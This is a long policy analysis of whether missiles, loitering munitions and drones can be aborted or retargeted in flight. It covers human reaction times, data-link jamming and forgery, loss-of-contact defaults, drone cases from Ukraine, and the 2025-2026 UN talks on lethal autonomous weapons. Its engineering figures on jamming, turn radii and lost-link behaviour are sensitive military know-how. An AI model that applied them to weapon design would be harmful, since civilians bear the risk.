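An abort lets a person stop an attack when circumstances change, such as when a bus pulls up beside the target, whereas self-destruct timers and batteries make a weapon harmless after a set period regardless of events. Horowitz and Scharre rejected requiring that weapons can be aborted or retargeted in flight, partly for lack of precedent and partly because they thought it infeasible. Feasibility depends on engineering and varies enormously between an artillery shell and a cruise missile.

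### What an abort needs

To stop an attack, an operator needs a working data link to the weapon, information that shows a reason to stop, and time to decide. The weapon must also be able to turn away or end its flight safely. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have aborted their interceptor, but their display did not show that the aircraft was friendly. A howitzer crew might see through a drone's camera that a bus is driving towards their target but have no way to stop the shell.

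An abort requires a simpler communications link than remote control. A small receiver that responds to one coded command would be enough, and the weapon would not have to transmit anything. But the sender would get no pictures from the weapon and no confirmation that the command had arrived. Information showing the need to abort would have to come from another drone, a scout or headquarters.

A missile diverted from its target still comes down somewhere with its warhead and remaining fuel. Planners can choose empty ground along the route in advance, but there may be none within reach near a town. A propeller drone is much easier to call off because it can climb and circle while its operator decides what to do.

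Retargeting also takes fuel, room to manoeuvre and a new target that someone has judged lawful. A drone flying at 30 m/s with five minutes of battery left cannot reach anything more than 9 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s² (about 2 g) turns in a circle with a radius of 4.5 km, so it cannot turn in time to hit a truck it is about to pass.

The legal judgement may be the slowest part of retargeting a weapon. An operator can abort an attack without knowing anything about other targets. Before she redirects the weapon, she has to ask the same questions about the new target that planners asked about the original, possibly in a minute instead of a day. Planners can approve alternative targets before launch, but their information about those targets may be out of date by the time the operator needs one.

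### How much time there is

If the reason to stop comes from the weapon's own camera, the time available is:

time to spare = distance at which the target area comes into view ÷ speed − time the human loop takes

The human loop starts when something changes in the picture and ends when the weapon receives the command. It might take 10 seconds: one for the picture to arrive, three for the operator to notice the change, four to decide, one to press the control and one for the command to reach the weapon. These figures are illustrative and do not describe particular weapons.

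| Weapon | Target area in view from | Time until impact | Time to spare after a 10-second loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s | 5 km | 17 s | 7 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s | 5 km | 6 s | None |
| Drone at 30 m/s | 1 km | 33 s | 23 s |

The weapon needs some of the spare time to turn. With the same sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², the slower missile would move a little over 400 metres to one side in its 7 seconds. If the operator took 15 seconds instead of 10, the missile would have less than 2 seconds to turn and would move less than 30 metres, which would not save a bus parked next to the target.

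The length of the human loop is the least certain figure. An operator already watching one target with a finger on the control might need only 2 seconds, which would leave even the 900 m/s missile between 3 and 4. An operator supervising several drones might need 30 seconds, which would leave the 30 m/s drone about 3. The communications link can add further delay. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that pilots of small drones in Ukraine cope with signal delays of two to three seconds. A drone at 30 m/s flies up to 90 metres in that time.

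Operators often have far more time if the reason to stop comes from a source other than the weapon. A cruise missile that flies 1,600 km at 240 m/s is in the air for nearly two hours. If a scout near the target reports halfway through the flight that buses have arrived, the operator has about 55 minutes to respond. Even a missile that flies 100 km at 900 m/s takes 111 seconds. If a drone were watching the target and the missile had a receiver, an operator could abort the strike during most of the flight.

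No weapon allows people to intervene right up to impact. If the control loop takes 10 seconds, nobody can respond to anything that happens during the last 300 metres of a 30 m/s drone's flight, or the last 3 km of a 300 m/s missile's. Designers can therefore approach, but never fully meet, ICRAC's condition that the operator must be able to react to any change.

Designers can sometimes give the operator more time to abort or retarget. A munition that finds a tank by itself could report it and circle for 20 seconds before diving, though the delay would use some battery power and some targets would be lost. This isn't possible with a missile that cannot loiter.

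### Weapons that people can and cannot stop

Shells and unguided bombs have no receiver and no means of steering. A bomb dropped from 5,000 metres takes about 32 seconds to land, ignoring air resistance, so the crew might have time for a quick decision but no way to act on it. Engineers could in principle fit a fuze that a radio command switches off, but the bomb would still hit the ground at high speed and leave a dud for someone to clear.

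How much control people have over a homing missile after launch depends on what it homes on. A laser-guided missile follows a laser spot, so the person aiming the laser can steer the missile onto empty ground if a civilian appears early enough. Many long-range air-to-air missiles receive updates on the target's position from the aircraft that fired them until their own radar takes over, and the receiver they use for this could also take an abort command. Missiles that home on heat or on radar emissions, such as the HARM, usually receive nothing after launch. The HARM flies for long enough that the crew that fired it could abort it if it had a receiver.

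High speed alone doesn't make an abort impossible. Test ranges commonly fit missiles with a receiver and a small explosive charge so that a safety officer can destroy one that strays. But during a test, the officers track the missile throughout its flight, and no enemy is trying to jam the signal.

The US Navy has been able to redirect a cruise missile in flight since 2004, when the Block IV version of the Tomahawk entered the fleet. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, says in *Tomahawk* (2025) that operators can use a two-way satellite link to switch the missile to any of 15 targets stored before launch, or to any point for which they have coordinates. The missile can also loiter over an area and send back information from its camera. Its manufacturer, RTX, claims in *Modern, mature, powerful* that it can loiter for hours and change course instantly on command.

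The Tomahawk remained affordable with a satellite link. *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that an assistant secretary of the Navy said the new version cost taxpayers half as much as the old one. The Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon in this role, since people choose the points it flies to. It does show that a missile can carry a usable link over a very long distance, though not how often a crew would learn of a reason to redirect it. The trade publication Defense Update notes that the Tomahawk can transmit photos of the target seconds before striking. These help to confirm what it hit, but at 240 m/s the missile is only 1.2 km away five seconds before impact, which usually leaves a person too little time to call off the strike.

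Many torpedoes trail a thin wire or optical fibre back to the submarine that fired them. The crew can steer the torpedo, change its target or shut it down until the wire breaks or they cut it, after which the torpedo typically continues with its own sonar. A torpedo that runs 15 km at 25 m/s takes ten minutes, so the crew usually have plenty of time to intervene. But they mostly follow the target by sound, and can't tell from that whether a ship has civilians on board. Armies have used wire-guided anti-tank missiles, which a gunner steers until they hit, since the 1950s, so the ability to redirect a weapon in flight is older than the debate about autonomy.

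Loitering munitions are well suited to an abort because they are slow and can try again. The American company AeroVironment sells its Switchblade munitions with a "wave-off" feature. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), an operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort at any time, then attack the same target or another one. The larger model flies up to 80 km and can circle several times to confirm a target before attacking. In Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, the company claims that an operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact", though this probably assumes an attentive operator watching one target.

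AeroVironment has kept the feature in its current models. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) reports that the company had delivered thousands of Switchblades over 13 years, so deliveries began about three years before Horowitz and Scharre published their primer. The Switchblade is an easier case than the Harpy because a person selects its target. But the Harpy's manufacturer also makes the Harop, a later munition with a camera and a data link that let an operator break off an attack, so a munition that can search for hours can evidently carry the equipment needed to abort.

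A supervisor who switches off a defensive gun stops the next engagement but cannot recall the rounds already fired, which take only a second or two to reach a missile 1.5 km away. The switch is still useful against a repeated fault, such as a gun that mistakes one friendly aircraft after another for a missile. Systems that fire guided interceptors can also let the operator abort an interceptor in flight, as Patriot does, though the time is short. An incoming missile at 600 m/s covers 12 km in 20 seconds, so it travels half that distance if the operator takes 10 seconds to reconsider.

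### What a data link costs

Jamming is the most obvious risk of relying on a data link. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator's transmitter is 20 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times as strong. The drone therefore tends to lose contact near the target, when the operator can see the target most clearly but has the least time to abort or retarget.

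CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 30 m/s spends its last 10 seconds inside a 300-metre radius. If the human loop takes another 10 seconds, the operator can act only on what she could see when the drone was at least 600 metres away. Larger jammers cut contact much earlier. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes a Russian system that could potentially jam Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over 20 square kilometres. If that area is a circle centred on the target, the drone would be out of contact for its last 2.5 km, or about 84 seconds. A picture in the article shows one of these jammers shortly before a Ukrainian drone hit it, so the protection is far from complete.

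Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and a commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones. Protection against jamming can go out of date quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months.

A transmission can also reveal the sender's location, so a drone's video feed may expose the drone, and the operator's commands may expose the operator. This is a real danger for crews near the front. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* lists hunting Ukrainian drone operators among Russia's priorities in one part of Donetsk. A satellite link reduces the problem because the operator can sit far away. Transmitting would still be unwise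 for a submarine that has just launched a missile, so someone ashore would have to send any abort command.

An enemy might also forge commands. According to Defense Update, the Tomahawk's shipboard control system was tested against simulated cyber attacks because its network connection could be a weakness. Encryption helps, and so does giving each command a code that only someone with the right key can produce. If each code works only once, an enemy cannot record a genuine command and send it again. Captured equipment and a compromised control station are harder to guard against.

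An enemy that forges an abort command can waste a missile, but one that forges a retargeting command might turn the missile on civilians or on the army that launched it. A receiver that accepts only an abort is therefore considerably safer than one that accepts new coordinates, and the risk of forgery is a stronger argument against allowing retargeting than against allowing an abort.

The communications link to a weapon may also belong to someone else. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces, disrupted Ukrainian crews who intercept attack drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed. An army that depends on a commercial network to stop its weapons can quickly lose that ability if the company changes its settings.

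Price and weight used to be strong arguments against putting data links on expendable weapons, such as the American LOCAAS. Those arguments have weakened. According to Associated Press (2026), the Dart, a Ukrainian strike drone made from polystyrene, wood and 3D-printed parts, carries a Starlink terminal.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. Usually, a pilot finds the target through the drone's camera and marks it, and software then steers the drone towards it. Pilots call this target lock. A Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that he could mark a car from 2 to 3 km away and the drone would adjust to it. By then Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some in thousands of drones.

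Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, blames lost connections on the way many drones are built as well as on jamming, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. On the Hornet, for example, a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* gives the same account and adds that pilots frequently lose the signal shortly before impact.

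A drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person has chosen the target. After contact is lost, it is more like a homing missile fired from a kilometre or two away, because the choice of target can no longer be reversed. If a family's car stops beside the marked truck in the last few seconds, nobody can stop or divert the drone. If the link works to the end, the pilot may have a little influence. CSIS reports that pilots using one common system can make only small corrections after lock-on, which help them hit a weak spot on a tank but are not enough to abort the strike.

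Automatic guidance in the final approach attracts militaries because it appears to make strikes more likely to succeed. From interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, CSIS estimates that it raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The interviewees had reasons to give optimistic figures, and other evidence is mixed. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted reports of faults in the lock-on function of Russia's Lancet munition. Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* article reports that Russia seems to have fixed them, with crews using the function in about a third of attacks.

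Control links have also improved. Crews can control the Zozulia, a heavy Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian supply routes to Crimea, by satellite internet from anywhere in Ukraine (Farrell, 2026, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*). A soldier in the unit that flies the Dart told Associated Press that eight out of ten sorties now succeed, whereas a few months earlier about eight in ten failed. His figure doesn't isolate the effect of the satellite link, but a drone that often lost contact early in its flight could hardly do so well.

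Both armies also use drones controlled through an optical fibre that unreels behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they adopted these on a large scale after having difficulties with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. Russian crews leave some on the ground beside supply roads and activate them when a possible target approaches. The fibre limits the range and can break, but it lets operators control drones that wait for targets where radio links fail, a task many autonomous weapons are meant to do without an operator.

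Other weapons have operated with less human control. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in lorries. UNIAN reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets. The planners had chosen the bases and the kind of target, but nobody could check what was at the end of the route once a drone had lost its signal.

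On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators sent it to the general area and that software then chose the final target, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the investigators found small Nvidia computers but no communication antennas in the wreckage of this and other drones. Nobody could have called off a drone without an antenna once it was in the air. However, the investigators belong to one side in the war, and a missing antenna does not show what the software was programmed to find.

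The December 2026 edition of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The analyst Rob Lee told the BBC that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. An abort function would be most useful on these drones, but designers who leave out the antenna needed to receive an abort command save weight and money and give the enemy nothing to jam.

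The war is therefore good evidence that long-range links work on cheap drones, and that they often fail in the last seconds. It is much weaker evidence about how useful an abort is. Armies publish videos of hits and count successful sorties, but hardly anyone publishes the number of attacks that operators broke off because a civilian appeared, and success rates don't show how many civilians were spared.

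### When contact is lost

Designers have to decide what a weapon does when its link fails. The main choices are to continue, return or self-destruct. If designers don't choose, the weapon may crash, which Euromaidan Press suggests could happen to a drone whose Starlink connection is jammed.

A weapon that continues after losing contact with its operator may do one of three things. It may only keep flying. CSIS describes a "cruise control" mode that a pilot activates when interference begins, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot regains contact. The weapon may also finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, as target lock does. Or it may keep searching and attack something that nobody has looked at. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to the target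 area, where the drones would search by themselves if contact failed. He warned that a system error on an unsupervised 200 km flight could endanger civilians or the army's own troops.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive distinguished between the last two. If a drone carried a weapon whose targets people were supposed to select, designers had to ensure that the weapon would not engage targets that no authorised operator had selected if communications were lost. Target lock would satisfy that rule. The rule did not apply to weapons the Pentagon had approved as autonomous from the start.

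Returning to base when the link is lost suits reusable drones better than munitions, because few crews want a munition to come back with a live warhead. Returning also requires fuel and a reliable position, and the jamming that cuts the link often disrupts satellite navigation. An enemy who knows about this default can send the weapons home by jamming the link.

If a munition destroys itself on losing contact, the enemy can influence where its warhead explodes. A jammer in a town, for example, will make such munitions explode over or near the town. Designers also have to allow for brief interruptions, since a Hornet that exploded whenever a dive broke its satellite connection would never reach a target. A grace period of 20 seconds would solve that, but a munition at 30 m/s flies 600 metres in that time and may hit something before it self-destructs.

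An invented example shows why armies prefer to let weapons finish an attack. Suppose pilots mark 100 targets and lose contact in 40 of the attacks before impact. Suppose also that in 2 per cent of all attacks, a reason to stop arises after the point where contact would be lost. If the drones continue after losing contact, they will carry out an expected 0.8 strikes that should have been stopped. If they break off, they will carry out none, but the army will give up about 39 legitimate attacks. On a busy street, where a reason to stop might arise in 20 per cent of attacks, breaking off would prevent 8 strikes that should have been stopped and 32 legitimate ones. The example overstates the value of the communications link, since it assumes that a pilot in contact would always notice the problem in time.

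The right default for a weapon that loses its link therefore depends on the place, and crews could set it before launch. If a person has just chosen a truck on an empty road as the target, finishing the attack seems defensible. Near homes, the weapon should break off, and a munition that is still searching for a target should not attack anywhere. It could hold its course or circle while it tries to reconnect, then fly to a place that planners have approved and disable its fuze there. This would still go wrong if the enemy had falsified its position, but it is better than letting the jammer determine whether the weapon hits a town or crashes.

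### Where the claim holds

| Weapon | Abort after launch | Retarget after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shells and unguided bombs | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| Missiles that home on heat or radar emissions | Rarely possible today; feasible with a receiver if someone else is watching the target | Rarely feasible |
| Laser-guided missiles | Feasible until the last seconds | Feasible over short distances |
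| Cruise missiles with two-way links | Feasible for most of the flight | Feasible if someone has checked the new target |
| Wire-guided torpedoes | Feasible until the wire breaks | Feasible until the wire breaks |
| Loitering munitions | Feasible with a link, except where jamming cuts it | Feasible within the remaining battery life |
| Supervised guns | Only the next engagement | Not feasible for rounds in flight |
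| Supervised interceptor missiles | Feasible with some systems, in very little time | Rarely feasible |

Horowitz and Scharre's claim is right about shells, bombs, gun rounds and most fire-and-forget missiles. But it was already too broad in 2015, because the Navy had been using a redirectable Tomahawk for eleven years. Their scepticism is more justified for retargeting than for aborting, because retargeting requires a second lawful target and an enemy could gain more by forging the command.

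Aborting or retargeting after launch is most practical for the weapons that matter most in this debate, those that search for their own targets. They have to stay in the air long enough to find a target, which also gives an operator time to intervene. A loitering munition flies slowly enough to circle while someone checks the target, and it can carry a communications terminal of a kind that already fits on a polystyrene drone.

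Heavy jamming is the main exception, though it is more a reason to set careful defaults than to leave out the receiver. Underwater vehicles are another exception, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. A vehicle on a month-long patrol might surface once a day to listen for orders, so an abort command could take up to 24 hours to arrive.

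## What international rules should demand of designers and users

A munition that searches for its own targets can usually carry a receiver, so a treaty could require designers to fit one. From 2024 to 2026, governments debated this and other demands in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group had to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Its Dutch chair revised a draft between rounds of talks.

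### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was a provisional draft, because no delegation was committed to any part of it until all had accepted the whole. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still meets this definition if the target's parameters are set beforehand, so the draft covers a munition that a crew has programmed to look for tanks.

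One clause forbids the use of such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Under another, states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through a list of measures. Users should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects adequately, including by limiting its target types, its duration and area of operation, and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only "military objects". States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

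The draft includes, in some form, most of the design properties that UNIDIR discussed in 2014, but it omits the word "predictable". An earlier version said effects should be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) urged the group to restore that language. It also asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, because the draft told states to ensure control but did not forbid weapons that made it impossible.

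The draft gives no figures for these limits. A weapon confined to one province for one month would comply, provided its users could still anticipate its effects. Amended Protocol II could set periods of 30 and 120 days because it dealt with one kind of mine, whereas this draft covers everything from ships' guns to underwater vehicles. A maximum strict enough for a town would make little sense on the open sea. But without figures, the clause depends on how honestly each army judges what it can anticipate.

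The restriction to "military objects" is also looser than it may appear. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it as a limit to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, but the December wording omits "by nature". It would therefore let an army launch a munition at a civilian bus carrying troops, even though the troops might get off before the munition arrived.

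### What "and/or" concedes

Suppose a crew launches a munition that searches for radars in a fixed area, can attack once, cannot change its own instructions, and destroys itself after two hours. It has no receiver, so nobody can stop the attack if a radar truck pulls into a hospital yard after ninety minutes. The munition still complies with the design measures in the December draft. The general rules of IHL apply to the decision to launch, but the clause on deactivation does not require designers to do anything more.

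Under this wording, those who think control can be settled before launch therefore get almost everything they want on aborting an attack. A designer who may choose "A and/or B" may choose B alone. The "and" might encourage some designers to provide both, but it doesn't oblige them to.

Even the first half of the clause does not require a way to abort an attack. It concerns deactivating the weapon, and an army might consider it timely to switch off a sea mine within an hour of a ceasefire, which would not protect a ferry already approaching the mine. The clause also doesn't mention a veto over individual engagements.

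Some concession is reasonable. A submerged vehicle may receive no signals for a day, and a jammed munition may receive none at all. A rule that always required deactivation by a person would outlaw both, and consensus on such a rule was never likely. The ICRC has also accepted self-destruction as a fallback, but only where users cannot feasibly intervene. The December draft omits that condition. Its "and/or" gives the maker of a cheap loitering munition the same freedom to leave out a receiver as the maker of a submarine drone, and neither has to explain the omission.

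### Whether a judgement must still count after launch

In the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, much of the argument was about what people must be able to do once the weapon is active. The chair had proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Under this proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. Ireland wanted to add that they must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation.

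In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, Singapore objected that Ireland's phrase implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that it did not think the phrase demanded constant control. It said that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. A judgement made before activation could sometimes be enough, but the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

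Pakistan pointed out that, under the chair's version, a commander could meet the requirement by predicting in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, regardless of how much power she had over the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

Norway's reading answers much of Singapore's objection. The supervisor of a ship's gun can act on a new judgement by switching the gun off, without controlling every shot. The crew of the two-hour munition lacks that option because the munition has no receiver, and the real difference between the two readings concerns weapons of this kind. Ireland's text would have come close to requiring an abort for such a munition, though it did not use the word.

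Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances and asked for the words "where appropriate". Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC pointed out that two of the measures already required only that a user "can" do something, so an army had to be able to limit or deactivate its weapon but did not have to do so on any given occasion. Making even that ability optional would leave very little of the requirement.

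### Why states want different rules

The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement in distinguishing targets, assessing proportionality and taking precautions. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States objects to limits that ignore the operational context or the capabilities of the system, and insists that commanders, operators and the people who design or approve weapons stay accountable. This position matches the Pentagon's directive, which calls for "appropriate" levels of judgement.

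American diplomats have also pointed out that IHL does not list human control as a requirement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that Britain accepted this but replied that human control is nonetheless essential for complying with IHL. The ICRC took a similar position in September, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself. These positions are closer than the speeches about killer robots suggest. They differ more on whether measures taken before launch are always enough to control the effects.

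Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the experts had finished. But he thought states should decide for themselves which forms and methods of control to use. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian benefits. However, if every state chooses its own form of control, a state can launch a drone with no antenna and maintain that its programming was the control.

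Türkiye stated its reservations hours before the experts adopted their report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and judgement should not imply "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. She understood the clause on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions that a person had authorised in advance, including navigation and self-protection. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it accepted the word "must" only as a reference to each state's existing obligations. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

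It is reasonable to authorise navigation changes in advance, so that a munition can turn to avoid a hill without waiting for an operator's approval. Prior authorisation is harder to accept for changes to the search area. If a commander approves a rule that lets the munition enlarge its search area by 5 km whenever it is following a vehicle, a person has authorised the change, but the limit no longer confines the munition to an area that someone has assessed.

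Austria and other supporters of a binding protocol think relying on existing law is inadequate because states interpret it so differently. Austria told the preparatory meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law itself, and that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Panama had argued in the experts' session that human control is also needed to establish who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law.

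The disagreement over Article 57(2)(b), the duty to cancel an unlawful attack, supports Austria's point. Governments can all accept the duty and still disagree about whether it forbids launching a weapon that nobody can call back. A new rule could settle that question, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and those that now prefer national discretion would be the least likely to join.

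### What the experts adopted in September

The group reached consensus on a non-binding report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Governments could use the report as the starting point for a treaty.

Human Rights Watch reported that the text describes the weapons it covers, affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. It also reported that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to ethical considerations. In *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, the Cypriot newspaper Politis relays a *Washington Post* report that Russia and the United States played a decisive part in weakening the safeguards.

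It is less clear what happened to the limits and the deactivation clause. Human Rights Watch (2026), urging the group to keep both provisions, noted that the chair's paper still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon and an assurance that only a human could change its targets and mission parameters during the last session. Türkiye's statement shows that the clause on mission parameters was in the text on the final evening. The chair's wording already no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC had asked the group to restore it. Norway thought that requiring new authorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intent.

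Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions neither the limits nor deactivation, but the list is only a summary. The chair later told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control, together with "relevant measures", but did not name them. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, who thought the text had lost a great deal "in the last hours". Austria also complained that important paragraphs had disappeared late. These accounts do not confirm whether the limits and deactivation survived. That can be checked in the adopted text, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

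| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report adopted on 4–5 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
| Unlawful weapons | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Some restriction kept; exact wording unconfirmed |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Unconfirmed |
| Limit on number of engagements | Included | Missing from the chair's text during the last session; return unconfirmed |
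| Attacks only on "military objects" | Included | Missing from the July draft; return unconfirmed |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system itself | A clause was in the text hours before adoption; final wording unconfirmed |
| Deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Included | Unconfirmed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
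| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent, but restored by July | References removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Reference removed |

Removing "design and development" matters because a user cannot add a receiver or a second fuze at the moment of activation. The loss may be limited, because an army that may not use weapons without certain features has a reason not to buy them, and Türkiye's statement refers to legal reviews, which can catch a bad design before it enters service. But the December draft would have had states take the rules into account while engineers could still change the weapon, which costs considerably less than rejecting it after a factory has made ten thousand.

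The deletion of "predictable" is easier to defend. Some delegations had told the chair that this and related words were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law and had no shared meaning, and UNIDIR had conceded years earlier that it was unclear how to measure predictability. The law is also concerned mainly with a weapon's effects, so a munition that recognises targets erratically may be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea.

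The replacement is weak, though. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when he introduced his revised draft on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". He later described the adopted report in similar terms. Patriot would have passed that test in 1991 despite its timing error, because engineers understood the error, but their understanding did not help the crew.

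The definition may also exclude some weapons that search for their targets. Shortly before adoption, the chair explained that it depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a category of targets, within which the system chooses, from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that attacks a specific group seems to fall outside the definition. This exclusion is sensible for a bomb whose submunitions fall on a column of tanks that the pilot can see, but more doubtful for a swarm of drones that has to hunt the tanks one by one because they have scattered since launch. If the swarm still counts as attacking the same "specific group", none of the limits in the text would apply to it.

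### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to start those negotiations. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

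The word "negotiate" was deliberately avoided because some delegations would not accept it, the conference president said, in remarks carried by the Swiss broadcaster RTS and reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Anews explains that it could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty.

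Support for binding rules had grown, although the counts measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that backed a treaty during the November conference. In the CCW, however, a single objection can block a decision that a majority supports.

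Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a *Guardian* report, singles out Russia for obstructing the talks from the first day and says American diplomats sought a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among states that preferred a non-binding text, but elsewhere reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some governments may prefer a non-binding text but be willing to accept a protocol.

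Supporters could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they would not need consensus. They might then get a stricter treaty, as the states that banned cluster munitions did in 2008, but the main producers probably would not join. A protocol that Russia and the United States could join might be so loose that neither would have to change a weapon. Settling good wording first still has some value, because armies can copy it into purchasing contracts before any treaty exists.

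### What the next draft could require

The experts could split the "and/or" clause into two requirements. Any weapon that moves in search of targets would need a way to make itself harmless after a set time. Its users would also have to be able to stop it during the mission, unless its designers could show that a data link was impracticable for its intended role. That exception would probably cover a vehicle on a month-long patrol under the ice, but usually not a munition that flies for half an hour over farmland. Jamming in some places would not justify omitting a receiver, since the same munition will often fly where nobody is jamming it.

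The text should also specify what happens when contact fails, which the December draft did not mention. At a minimum, a munition that has lost its link should not pick targets by itself where civilians may be present. Without this rule, a designer could fit a receiver and still let the weapon search a town for an hour after the enemy jams the signal.

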